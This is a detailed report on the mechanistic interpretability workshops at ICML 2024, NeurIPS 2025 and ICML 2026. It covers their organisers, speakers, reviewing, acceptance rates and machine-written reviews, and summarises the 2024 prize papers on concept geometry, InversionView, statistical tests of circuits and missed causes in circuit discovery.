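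The committees include people from both companies and universities, as they should on the bridge view. More tellingly, several of the organisers who joined in 2025 came from the older interpretability research that the forum community had been slow to cite. In 2018 Wattenberg, Been Kim and others published a method for measuring how much a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, affects an image classifier's decision. In the same year Adebayo, Kim and others tested the popular saliency methods that Olah had wanted to get away from. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers and found that some of the methods still highlighted much the same pixels. Critics wanted mechanistic interpretability researchers to test their own methods with similar scepticism.

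Wiegreffe is the clearest example of a critic on the committee. The organisers of the second workshop could have read her essay with Saphra, which takes some of its examples from Nanda's guide, before NeurIPS listed her alongside Nanda. It is unclear how much she did, because the two San Diego lists are inconsistent about her. Committee membership alone also doesn't show who made decisions about papers.

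The committee would have needed some new members even if nobody on it had cared about openness, because Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues expected the organising team of a repeat workshop to include people who had not run it before. They also asked for diversity of viewpoint, gender, race, employer and seniority. Seven of the twelve people on NeurIPS's list were new, which was well beyond a token change.

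The 2026 workshop in Seoul had six organisers. Nanda, Lee, Arditi and Soligo had served on the NeurIPS committee, while J Rosser of Oxford and Iván Arcuschin of Poseidon Research were new. Wattenberg, Adebayo, Wiegreffe and Geiger, who came from the older tradition, did not return. The committee had shrunk from twelve to six, so some members had to leave, and serving for one year is normal for such unpaid work. Still, the 2026 list does not show a lasting merger of the two communities.

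Nanda is the only person who helped organise all three workshops. Many of the first workshop's organisers returned for the second, but only Nanda and three colleagues who had joined in 2025 returned for the third. Two of the field's critics, Yonatan Belinkov and Stephen Casper, are on none of the committee lists. The lists don't show whether anyone asked them to join.

### The speakers

David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, gave the first talk in Vienna, at the first workshop named for mechanistic interpretability. He had co-written the 2022 paper on model editing that Nanda, one of the organisers, chose not to class as mechanistic in his guide. Bau's opening talk suggests that this boundary mattered little to the organisers in practice.

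Asma Ghandeharioun spoke in the afternoon. She had developed Patchscopes with Geva and others. The technique copies an activation from one computation into another, where a suitable prompt leads the model to describe in words what the activation contains. Chris Olah gave the last talk, by video link. ICML discouraged remote talks but allowed them in special circumstances.

At noon the organisers held an hour-long panel discussion with Naomi Saphra of Harvard, Atticus Geiger, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. EleutherAI is a non-profit that trains language models and releases them for anyone to study. Geiger was one of the workshop's organisers, and Conmy worked at the same company as another organiser, Nanda. Saphra came from the NLP community. Her essay with Wiegreffe had not yet appeared, so her invitation can't have been a response to it.

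The ICML workshop's timetable ran for eight hours:

| Use of the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Welcome and three invited talks | 1.5 |
| Contributed talks (one session of orals, two of spotlights) | 2 |
| Two poster sessions | 2 |
| Panel discussion | 1 |
| Lunch and coffee | 1.5 |

Researchers who had submitted papers therefore filled half the day, and the invited speakers filled less than a fifth. This is roughly what ICML's criteria encouraged. It also fits the bridge view, since a researcher who had only posted on a forum could present work to the same audience as Bau and then answer questions about it for an hour. The organisers had also planned a hands-on tutorial in TransformerLens, a software package for inspecting language models that Nanda had helped to write, but the final timetable has no slot for it. A beginner would probably have gained more from the tutorial than from another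 talk.

The organisers invited three keynote speakers to San Diego: Olah again, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce. The NeurIPS workshop's site listed none of them with a university affiliation, so academics were better represented on the committee. Kim's earlier work on concepts and saliency came from the kind of interpretability research that the forum community used to call traditional. The programme also included at least two poster sessions, the second of which has its own entry in the conference schedule, NeurIPS's *Posters (Session 2)* (2025).

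Olah, who coined the field's name, gave two of the six invited talks at the first two workshops, more than anyone else. For San Diego, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshops and allowed them only to make a brief introduction or moderate a panel. Geiger, an organiser of the Vienna workshop, was a panellist there. The San Diego rule would have let him moderate the panel, but he would at least have had to explain why he was taking part as an ordinary panellist.

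### The audience

The figure of over 600 people in San Diego comes from Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next workshop. Lee was one of the San Diego organisers, and high attendance helps such a proposal. They don't explain how they counted, so the total could include people who came for only one talk. Still, the figure is plausible. The organisers of a workshop on generative AI and law wrote in ICML's 2024 programme that over 400 people had attended their first meeting in person the year before. About 24,500 people attended NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025, so on these figures roughly one in forty came to the workshop at some point.

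ICML was smaller, with 9,095 people taking part in person or online in 2024. Nanda wrote in his forum announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), that anyone going to ICML would be very welcome. According to the workshop's site, attendees needed only a pass for ICML's workshop days, not a paper at the workshop, a main conference pass or a separate registration.

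A pass and a trip to Vienna still cost money, and ICML paid no travel costs, even for speakers. It gave each workshop five free registrations to share among organisers and participants. These costs matter in a field with many independent researchers, who have no department to cover them. ICML arranged live streaming and recording of the sessions in the room, and NeurIPS (2025) promised technical support for broadcasting its workshops. People at home could therefore watch the talks but would miss the conversations at the posters, which were a large part of the workshops' purpose.

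The evening social in Vienna was less open than the daytime programme. It ran from 18:30 "until late" and was by invitation only, although anyone could apply for an invitation through a form on the site. Limited space is an ordinary reason to restrict attendance. But newcomers find collaborators and supervisors through informal contacts, so if the organisers mostly picked people they knew, the social would have strengthened the existing circle. Whether they did is unclear, because the timetable doesn't list who applied or who got in.

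The next year, the organisers took a different approach and set up a public directory. One of them explained in Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates' *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025), a newsletter from three weeks before the San Diego workshop, that they had always found it frustrating to work out who was at NeurIPS. Any mechanistic interpretability researcher attending the conference could add their name, and others could then arrange to meet them in the days before the workshop. A doctoral student who knew nobody could use the directory as easily as a friend of the committee. It would have been less useful to an NLP researcher who studied the same networks but disliked the label, because it was meant for people who already considered themselves part of the field.

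NeurIPS scheduled CogInterp, a workshop on using cognitive science to interpret neural networks, for the same hours on the same Sunday as the mechanistic interpretability workshop. CogInterp's organisers wanted to describe the "cognitive processes" that lie between what a network does and the low-level mechanisms inside it, and to bring together cognitive scientists and AI interpretability researchers. Many people must have wanted to attend both workshops. ICML 2024 in Vienna had a similar clash, with a workshop on language models and cognition whose topics included how mechanistic interpretability in AI compares with its counterpart in neuroscience. The conferences set the timetables, so the organisers weren't to blame, but the clashes made it harder for one workshop to gather everyone who studies how networks work.

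### The dispute behind the 2026 programme

For Seoul, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno built the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious researchers, and also planned to showcase new methods. The theme fits what NeurIPS had praised in good workshops, that they explicitly contrasted "competing frameworks". It may also have helped a third application look fresh to chairs who were wondering whether to let the same people return.

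The field put its main disagreement at the centre of its own meeting, which suggests it is open to challenge. If the pragmatists are right, researchers should drop a circuit analysis as soon as a simpler method works, which is close to what critics wanted when they demanded baselines. The ambitious camp can answer that a method may solve today's problem without giving researchers the understanding they will need for the next one.

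But both camps consist largely of people who already call their work mechanistic interpretability. The older complaint, that the field ignored or renamed other people's findings, could apply to either camp. Researchers with other priorities have been setting up their own workshops. No workshop on the list NeurIPS published for December 2026 has "mechanistic" in its title, but the list includes *Interpretability as a Science* in Sydney, on rigorous foundations for understanding language models, and *Interpretability for Discovery* in Atlanta, on finding new knowledge inside AI models.

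## How papers were reviewed and how many were accepted

The organisers of the Vienna workshop took submissions on OpenReview from 12 to 29 May 2024. Authors submitted short or long papers anonymously, using the ICML template. On the workshop's ICML page, the organisers listed the work they most wanted: techniques (including tests of existing ones), close description of a network's components, superposition, practical applications, automation and basic science. In *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, Nanda also welcomed any work that brought researchers closer to a principled understanding of a model's internals, even if it wasn't "traditional" work in the field.

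Reviewers then judged each paper's originality, technical strength and relevance. These criteria suit ordinary research papers better than some of the other work the organisers had invited. A reviewer who applied them literally would have marked down a good coding tutorial or a clear explanation of somebody else's idea, because neither is original in the usual sense. The page has no separate criteria for such papers, so reviewers presumably had to decide for themselves how much originality to expect.

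One prospective author got some feedback before review, in the exchange *Would a tooling paper be appropriate for this workshop?* below Nanda's announcement. The author had found only one other package to compare their tool with and asked whether there were more. The reply named five, including nnsight and pyvene, that the paper ought to discuss as related work. Getting this feedback early was helpful because the workshop's schedule left only three weeks for such corrections, with decisions due on 23 June and final versions on 14 July. A reviewer who noticed a missing comparison could recommend rejection, or recommend acceptance and hope that the author would add it in that time. The organisers of BlackboxNLP also relied on authors to make such changes in 2025, when they allowed accepted archival papers one extra page to address reviewers' comments.

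### New conditions in San Diego

The organisers published the call for papers for the San Diego workshop on 13 July 2025, nearly six weeks before the deadline, and raised the limit for long papers to nine pages. They opened submissions on 5 August, so authors again had seventeen days to submit.

The bigger changes were to what authors could submit and what they had to acknowledge. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's organisers now invited replications, which repeat an earlier experiment to see whether the result holds and so would have done badly under a strict test of originality. Replications are especially valuable in a field where much of the evidence consists of a researcher's own reading of examples.

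The rule against hiding limitations is much easier to enforce when an author plays down a limitation than when the author omits it. A careful reviewer can notice, for instance, that the abstract is about language models in general while the experiments cover one small model. Nothing in the paper points to an omitted limitation, so the reviewer has to know already that a probe can find information the network never uses, or that a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. The rule therefore works only with the specialist reviewers whom the enclave view distrusts.

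The organisers recommended that authors who chose to share their code use a website that hides the owner's name, which implies that they kept the review blind. They didn't ask reviewers to run the code, and few reviewers would have had time to. Most reviewers probably checked that the code existed and that the paper described the experiment well enough for someone to repeat it. These checks fall well short of confirming the result, but they help a sceptical reader try to reproduce it later.

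A member of one team announced on 22 September that the organisers had chosen the team's paper as a spotlight (*Mechinterp Spotlight*, 2025). The organisers had therefore collected the reviews and made at least some of their decisions within a month.

NeurIPS seems to expect workshops to allow about a month for reviewing. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS (2026) suggested a submission date of 29 August, required decisions by 29 September, and reminded organisers that giving authors extra time would leave reviewers with less. Organisers who missed the decision deadline would lose their complimentary tickets and might lose the workshop. If the 2025 rules were similar, the San Diego organisers protected their reviewers' time by refusing to extend the submission deadline.

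### Finding enough reviewers

In their guidance for the 2025 workshops, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues asked organisers to recruit enough people for each paper to receive three reviews and for nobody to write more than three, so a workshop needs at least as many reviewers as submissions. The programme chairs of the Seoul workshop later counted 143 submissions for Vienna in 2024 and 320 for San Diego in 2025. To meet the guidance, the San Diego organisers needed 960 reviews from at least 320 people. The same standard would have required at least 143 reviewers in Vienna.

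This explains why the San Diego organisers asked first authors to review. If every paper came with one willing reviewer, the number of reviewers would keep pace with the number of papers. But they didn't require first authors to review, and someone who was first author on two papers was still only one reviewer. They appealed for volunteers when they published the call, when they opened submissions, and on the day before the deadline. They don't seem to have published how many people volunteered or how many reviews each paper received.

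Figures from another workshop at the same conference suggest that three reviews per paper was hard to achieve. UniReps (2025), a workshop on why different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways, had 205 submissions and a programme committee of 281 people. The committee wrote 521 reviews, about two and a half per submission and fewer than two per member. Some submissions may have needed fewer reviews, since UniReps also took posters of papers that a conference had already accepted. But the mechanistic interpretability workshop in San Diego had over a hundred more papers to review, so it probably didn't average many more reviews per paper.

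Asking authors to review can teach them something as well as supply more reviewers. A forum author who has to write three reviews learns what it is like to search eight or nine pages for the evidence behind a claim, and may write the next paper differently. This is one of the more plausible ways the workshops could have taught conference habits. But authors also have their own interests, and might be hard on a rival for one of the few talks or easy on a paper whose method they use. It isn't obvious which tendency is stronger.

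BlackboxNLP, the older workshop that critics wanted mechanistic interpretability researchers to attend, also uses some of its own authors as reviewers. The ACL proceedings for its 2025 edition name 53 reviewers, at least five of whom had papers in the volume.

### Seoul and the flood of submissions

The organisers of the third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop allowed a month between the call for papers and the deadline of 8 May 2026, then five weeks until the decisions on 12 June. They received 801 papers.

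The programme chairs, three of the six organisers, first ran two automatic checks, one for abstracts that an AI-text detector rated as heavily machine-written and one for references to papers that don't exist. One of the chairs then read each flagged paper, and they rejected 59 without review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the citations were flagrantly invented. Reviewing the remaining 742 papers three times each would have required more than 2,200 reviews. Area chairs, the senior reviewers responsible for a batch of papers, judged which ones met the workshop's standard.

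The reviews had also become less dependable. The detector flagged at least one passage as machine-written in half of them, and the whole text in 17%. The chairs found 24 heavily machine-written papers that had received both a clearly human review and a clearly machine-written one. On average, the machine-written review's score was 1.38 points higher. If one of a paper's three reviews was inflated by that much, the paper's average score would rise by nearly half a point, which could easily decide whether a borderline paper was accepted.

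Twenty-four papers is a small sample, and the detector can be wrong about a short text such as a review. The workshop accepted a much smaller share of the papers that read as machine-written than of the rest, so the final decisions seem to have been better than the worst reviews. Even so, this is the best-documented weakness in the reviewing at any of the three workshops, and the evidence comes from the people who ran the reviewing.

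### How many papers got in

The Vienna organisers accepted 93 of 143 submissions (65%). They later gave the number of submissions as "140+" on the NeurIPS workshop's site.

The organisers didn't give the number of acceptances for the San Diego workshop in their emails or on its site, so this report has no acceptance rate for 2025. Guessing it from the years before and after would be risky because the rules and the number of submissions changed so much.

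The programme chairs did not publish the total number of acceptances for Seoul, so the only acceptance figures come from informal posts. Stella Biderman, who had been a panellist in Vienna, first wrote that the workshop had accepted under 20% of its submissions. She then corrected this to fewer than 200 acceptances from about 800 submissions, a rate under 25%. Another person recalled a rate of 44%.

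These different figures could describe the same decisions. If the organisers filled the roughly 200 poster places in the hall, they accepted 25% of all submissions for presentation in Seoul, or 27% of the papers that went to reviewers. If they also accepted about 150 papers as virtual posters, the total would be around 350, or 44% of all submissions. The 150 is a guess chosen to match the 44%, and the person who recalled that percentage may have misremembered.

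The table sets the workshops beside two others of a similar kind.

| Workshop | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, Vienna 2024 | 143 | 93 | 65% |
| Mechanistic interpretability, San Diego 2025 | 320 | no public total | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability, Seoul 2026 | 801 | under 200 (informal) | under 25% |
| UniReps 2025 | 205 | 140 | 68% |
| BlackboxNLP 2025 | 99 | 57 | 58% |

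The Vienna workshop's acceptance rate was typical for a workshop, slightly lower than UniReps's and slightly higher than BlackboxNLP's. At Vienna's rate, BlackboxNLP would have accepted 64 papers instead of 57.

Both comparisons mix different kinds of submission. UniReps accepted 88 extended abstracts, 30 papers for published proceedings, 15 posters from conferences and seven blog posts. Without the conference posters, which other reviewers had already approved, its rate falls to 66%. Only 28 of BlackboxNLP's 57 acceptances were full papers. The preface to its proceedings doesn't divide the rejections by type, so the rate for full papers could be different from 58%. The organisers would have accepted 47% of full papers if 60 of the 99 submissions were of that type, or 70% if only 40 were.

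### What an acceptance rate can't measure

The lower acceptance rate in Seoul than in Vienna does not by itself show that the reviewers became much stricter. If Biderman's corrected figure is right, the workshop accepted a smaller share of its submissions than ICML's main conference, which accepted 26.6% that year, but that alone does not rebut the charge of loose standards. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the rate can be.

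A workshop's acceptance rate can fall even if its standard for accepting papers stays the same. Suppose a workshop accepts every paper that scores at least six out of ten. In its first year, 65 of 100 papers reach six, so its acceptance rate is 65%. The next year it receives 100 papers of the same quality and 200 weaker ones, of which only 20 reach six. It accepts 85 of 300 papers, or 28%.

If the reviewers are tired in the second year and also accept papers with a mark of five, that adds another 25, and the workshop accepts 110 of 300, or 37%. Its standard has dropped, but its acceptance rate is still far below the first year's 65%. Anyone who had only the two rates would conclude that the standard had risen.

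The real pool of submissions did change in roughly this way. Single-author papers made up about 9% of submissions for Vienna (around 13 papers) and 24% for Seoul (roughly 200). Some of the field's best-known results began as one person's project, but if reviewers had good reasons to reject most of these papers, the acceptance rate would have fallen even under Vienna's standard.

To accept papers at Vienna's rate, the Seoul organisers would have needed about 520 poster places, more than twice as many as they had. The acceptance rate without virtual posters therefore also depends partly on the size of the hall.

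The rules on duplicate submission, by contrast, can raise the acceptance rate. The Vienna organisers took papers that had already appeared at another workshop, but not ones that a conference had accepted. The Seoul organisers welcomed papers from ICML's own programme. Those papers had already passed a harder review and would probably be accepted at a high rate, which would raise the overall rate even if reviewers were no more lenient.

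The workshop's 25% acceptance rate is also not directly comparable to the main conference's 26.6%, because authors usually resubmit papers that ICML rejects to the next NeurIPS or ICLR, and each attempt counts as a new submission. If every paper in the field got in on its third attempt, each conference would report an acceptance rate of 33%, even though every paper was eventually accepted. A workshop that receives most of its papers only once doesn't have this backlog of resubmissions.

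The effect of paper length on acceptance rates is harder to adjust for. A four-page paper usually has room for only one claim, and reviewers may accept a modest claim with decent support when they would reject a long paper that made three claims but supported only two. If a workshop receives more short papers one year, its acceptance rate could rise even if reviewers are just as careful. The organisers haven't published acceptances by length, so outsiders can't estimate the size of this effect.

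The Vienna workshop accepted about two thirds of its submissions, and people wrote almost all the reviews. The Seoul workshop accepted a much smaller share for in-person presentation, and many of its reviews appear to have been machine-generated. Review was probably more careful in Vienna, even though the acceptance rate was higher.

### Looser than what?

Review was lighter than at the main conference, as is normal for a non-archival workshop. The written rules give little support to the charge that the mechanistic interpretability workshops were laxer than other workshops, particularly BlackboxNLP.

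At BlackboxNLP (2025), authors could submit either archival papers, for completed and original research, or non-archival abstracts, for work in progress or work that had appeared elsewhere. Archival papers could run to eight pages and went through double-blind review. Abstracts were two pages long and did not have to be anonymous. At the ICML 2024 workshop in Vienna, every submission went through double-blind review, including the four-page papers, so a researcher who had an early result and did not want to publish it formally faced a stricter process there than at BlackboxNLP.

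Reviewers of BlackboxNLP's archival papers had good reason to be demanding, because they were deciding what would go into permanent proceedings. The mechanistic interpretability workshops had no equivalent proceedings. A critic could fairly say that a forum author who chose the Vienna workshop avoided this test, but the same criticism applies to any non-archival paper, including nearly half of those BlackboxNLP accepted in 2025.

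The written rules are weakest on baselines, the subject of the critics' main complaint. In their call for papers for Vienna, the organisers suggested fair comparisons as a topic, along with ways to avoid "interpretability illusions", explanations that look convincing but turn out to be false. They didn't make a fair comparison one of the criteria for acceptance. A strict reviewer could demand one under the heading of technical strength, but a reviewer who shared the field's habits could overlook its absence without breaking any rule.

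Much depends on who the reviewers were. BlackboxNLP publishes its reviewers' names, but the websites for the Vienna and San Diego workshops list only organisers and speakers, so an outsider can't check how many reviewers came from the NLP tradition.

The two pools of reviewers may well have overlapped. BlackboxNLP's reviewers in 2025 included Michael Hanna, Nikhil Prakash and Zhengxuan Wu, and the Vienna organisers had cited work by each of them in their call. Hanna also gave one of BlackboxNLP's three contributed talks, on a circuit-finding library he had written with researchers from Anthropic. Organisers short of reviewers would have had good reason to ask people active in both communities.

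The reviews would be better evidence than the names. They would show whether reviewers asked for baselines and citations of earlier work, and whether the organisers overruled them when they did. The reviews of the 50 papers rejected from the Vienna workshop would be especially useful because they would show which faults were enough to keep a paper out. In 2026 the programme chairs were still only proposing that workshops make reviews public, so outsiders probably can't read most of the earlier ones. Without them, it is reasonable to suspect that reviewers applied looser standards in practice, but the rules don't support that suspicion and the acceptance rates can't settle it.

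## The prize papers of 2024

The organisers of the ICML workshop in Vienna offered $1,000 for the best paper, $500 for the second and $250 for the third. They could also award up to five honourable mentions, without prize money, and gave two. Critics had accused the field of neglecting baselines and earlier research, so it matters whether these five papers did better.

### Categories as shapes

A language model's last step is to choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word. By then the model has turned the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers), and it has another vector for every token it knows. It multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results. This total is the *dot product*, and a token's probability grows with it:

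P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the vector for the text x, and γ(y) is the vector for the token y. Two vectors at right angles have a dot product of zero.

Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which won first prize, studies concepts that have no opposite, such as "animal", and how the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "dog" fit together. Its four authors were all at the University of Chicago. Three of them had already made the idea of concepts as directions precise for concepts with a natural opposite, such as male and female, using pairs like "king" and "queen".

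Suppose a vector *a* represents "animal" and nothing else. Adding it to the text's vector should make animals more likely without favouring one animal over another. By the formula, adding *a* multiplies the odds of "dog" against "parrot" by exp(a · (γ(dog) − γ(parrot))). The odds stay the same only if the exponent is zero, so *a* must have the same dot product with "dog", "parrot" and every other animal. By the same reasoning, all words that aren't animals must share one dot product with *a*, which the authors set to zero by moving the origin of the space.

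This is also why a hierarchy should produce right angles. If a · (γ(dog) − γ(parrot)) is zero, then the step from "parrot" to "dog" is at right angles to the "animal" direction. Park and colleagues proved an equivalent result for whole concepts, in which the steps from "bird" to "mammal" and from "animal" to "mammal" are both at right angles to "animal". Their proof rescales the space, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

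The shared dot product also gives each concept's vector a length, so the vector identifies a point as well as a direction. The points for "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" are the corners of a tetrahedron, and the paper represents the whole category as this solid. A category with three members would be a triangle, and the general name for these shapes is a *simplex*. The workshop talk gave a condition for getting a simplex, which is that some context must exist to match any probabilities one chooses for the members. Each level of the hierarchy then has its own shape, at right angles to the level above.

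The researchers tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They took concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each concept, they searched for a direction along which its words lie close together and far from all other words. With suitable scaling, a perfect direction would give every word in the concept a score of 1 and every other word 0.

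In the version published at ICLR 2025, Park and colleagues reported that words held back from the search scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors so that words no longer matched their meanings. They found much the same in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They did not expect training to produce exact vectors, and they studied only the model's final step, not the layers before it.

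The most serious objection came from the forums, where critics claimed in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and a longer post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, that the same right angles appear practically everywhere in the space, including places where they shouldn't. The longer post makes the same claim about the shapes. The objection is worth taking seriously because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly always close to perpendicular, and any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. A plot of a tetrahedron is therefore weak evidence of anything. The shuffling test shows that the vectors capture something about meaning, but the critics were objecting to the angles between them.

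Later research has mostly accepted the observation but questioned the explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) confirms that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but traces it to how often words appear near one another in text, an explanation that doesn't require exact right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) extends the result to human languages. In LLaMA-3-8B and two other models, three languages from one family form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the direction for the family. Distances within these shapes also reflect how similar the languages are, to a degree that chance alone would not explain. The prize-winning method works only for concepts that fit in a single token, so it can't handle the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. *Linear Representations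 of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that can, and that also covers the model's intermediate layers.

### Finding the inputs behind an activation

The second prize went to *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), a new tool for reading the information in an activation. A researcher who uses a probe has to decide in advance what to look for, and *InversionView* was meant to remove that need. Two of its four authors were at Saarland University, one was at EPFL in Switzerland and one was at Microsoft Research India.

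They reasoned that an activation contains whatever is common to all the inputs that produce it. If a large set of sentences give nearly the same activation, and all they share is that John is the subject, then the activation records that the subject is John and has lost the rest. For an activation *z*, the set consists of every input *x* for which

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

where f(x) is the activation that *x* produces at the same place in the network, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in the three main studies.

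The set is usually far too big to list, so they trained a second network, the decoder, to find members of it. They ran many inputs through the original model, saved the activations, and trained the decoder to reproduce each input from its activation. To interpret a new activation, they had the decoder generate many candidate inputs from it, adding noise to the activation and raising the randomness of the decoder's choices to get more variety. Finally, they ran every candidate through the original model and measured how close its activation was to the one they were studying. This last step removes any wrong inputs the decoder generates, but the decoder could still miss whole groups of inputs, which would make an activation seem more specific than it is. They checked for this by listing the inputs exhaustively in one study and by constructing counterexamples by hand elsewhere.

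The paper's simplest example is a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8. It was right 99.53% of the time. In one input, the letter "g" appeared three times. After the first attention step, the activations for this input were similar to those for other inputs with three or four g's, so they encoded the letter but not the exact count. After the next step, they were similar only to those for inputs with three g's. In the following layer, they were also similar to those for inputs with three c's or three m's. The activations now encoded the count but little about the letter, which was no longer needed for the answer.

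A harder test was adding three-digit numbers, which a model with two layers of four attention heads each got right 98.01% of the time. To produce the first digit of the answer, three heads in the first layer fetch the hundreds digits, and the fourth fetches the tens digits to determine whether to carry. The model doesn't reliably take account of the ones digits. This usually makes no difference, but in 362 + 439 the tens digits add up to 9, so the 1 carried from the ones column changes the first digit of the answer from 7 to 8. According to Huang and colleagues, all of the model's mistakes come from not accounting for the ones digits. They also found activations that stored the sum of the two tens digits but not the digits themselves, and only when that sum was 9. Researchers using a probe would have found this only if they already suspected it.

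They also applied the method to a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The earlier team had used a series of specially designed experiments to work out what each of its 26 attention heads did. InversionView suggested a different interpretation for only three of them. In a preliminary fourth study, on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the authors recovered facts that the model was recalling and could sometimes predict when it would get one wrong.

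The authors confirmed the counting and addition results by intervening on activations. They admitted that reading the samples is slow when a model has many components, that they had tested nothing larger than GPT-2 XL, and that their distance measures treat every dimension as equally important. Another weakness is that they adjusted their threshold until the inputs inside it had something coherent in common. This gives researchers some room to find the pattern they hoped for, so the interventions are an important check.

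### Statistical tests for circuits

The third prize went to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether circuits published by other researchers have the properties attributed to them. Six of the eight authors were at Columbia University, one at the University of Michigan and one at FAR AI.

They treated a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subset of those edges. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the activations on all other edges with ones recorded on an altered input. For example, one model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 gives an altered input that still reads naturally but no longer requires a number above 73.

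An ideal circuit would perform as well as the whole model, contain everything the model needs for the task, and have no superfluous edges. The authors devised a strict test of each property:

1. *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on any given example. The authors allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
2. *Independence.* With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task, so its scores should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
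3. *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter. The authors added random paths to the circuit, measured how much the score changed when they removed an edge from one of these, and used the results as a standard for an edge that does nothing.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that converts an ordinary program into the weights of a transformer, so the right circuit is known. The others were the induction circuit, which continues repeated text; the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in code documentation; the greater-than circuit, which handles the dates above; and the circuit for the Mary and John example.

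| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |

The Tracr results suggest that the tests aren't impossibly strict. But among the discovered circuits, only ones from toy models passed any test, and both circuits from GPT-2 small failed them all. Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, had little effect on how closely the circuit matched the model.

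These circuits were still much better than random ones. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random selections of edges. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the full model more closely than random selections containing 90% of its edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more harm than removing an equal number of edges elsewhere in the model.

Oddly, for both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the activations throughout the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacements came from an altered sentence, but not when the researchers set the activations to zero. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it, because that damage depends partly on how it is removed.

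Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. In the strict tests, a circuit passes unless the data count clearly against it, so an insensitive test would pass bad circuits too. The authors acknowledged that they hadn't measured how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. They also warned that the lenient tests depend on how one measures a circuit's size, and that circuits tend to hold up poorly when the experimental set-up changes.

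### When either of two causes is enough

A circuit might fail because the search for it missed something. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) explained how this could happen even when a researcher makes no mistakes. Mueller, the sole author, was affiliated with Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel. The paper received an honourable mention.

Most methods for finding circuits change one component and check whether the output changes. This assumes that if A causes B, there would be no B without A. Philosophers have long known of a counterexample, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and each rock is enough to break it. If either of them hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test neither throw caused it to break.

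A network can have the same problem. Suppose two neurons, A₁ and A₂, feed a third, B, and B levels off once it has enough input. For example, B's activation might be 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10(A₁ + A₂))), where A₁ and A₂ are 1 when on and 0 when off.

| A₁ | A₂ | B |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.000 |
| on | off | 0.993 |
| off | on | 0.993 |
| off | off | 0.007 |

Switching off either neuron alone lowers B by only 0.007, but switching off both lowers it by 0.993. A researcher who tests them one at a time would therefore discard both. If the researcher instead removes A₁ from the circuit and then retests A₂, A₂ will look essential and stay in the circuit. But A₁ is still in the rest of the model and can keep B nearly unchanged without A₂, so the finished circuit could fail the independence test that Shi and colleagues devised.

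Mueller recommended switching components on as well as off. In the example, turning A₁ on when both neurons are off raises B from 0.007 to 0.993, which immediately identifies A₁. He also suggested searching over combinations of components, building up a set one component at a time because trying every combination would take far too long. He proposed testing new methods on toy models with built-in redundancy.

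Some attention heads in the Mary and John circuit are real examples of a related case. They are backups that take over only when the main heads fail. Removing a main head shows that it matters, but the backups' role can't be seen until the main heads are gone.

Mueller's second problem is that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component may affect the next one in a chain without measurably affecting the final output, and a method that selects only components with a measurable effect on the output will miss it.

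He illustrated this with Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a feature that helps it continue numbered lists, but their circuit did not show how the model computes that feature. Mueller reran their method with the feature, rather than the model's prediction, as the target. He found features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the second, and for increasing sequences in the third. He also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the texts he used more than how the model counts. Including every local cause would soon make a circuit too large to understand, so he advised using more varied texts to filter out the incidental ones.

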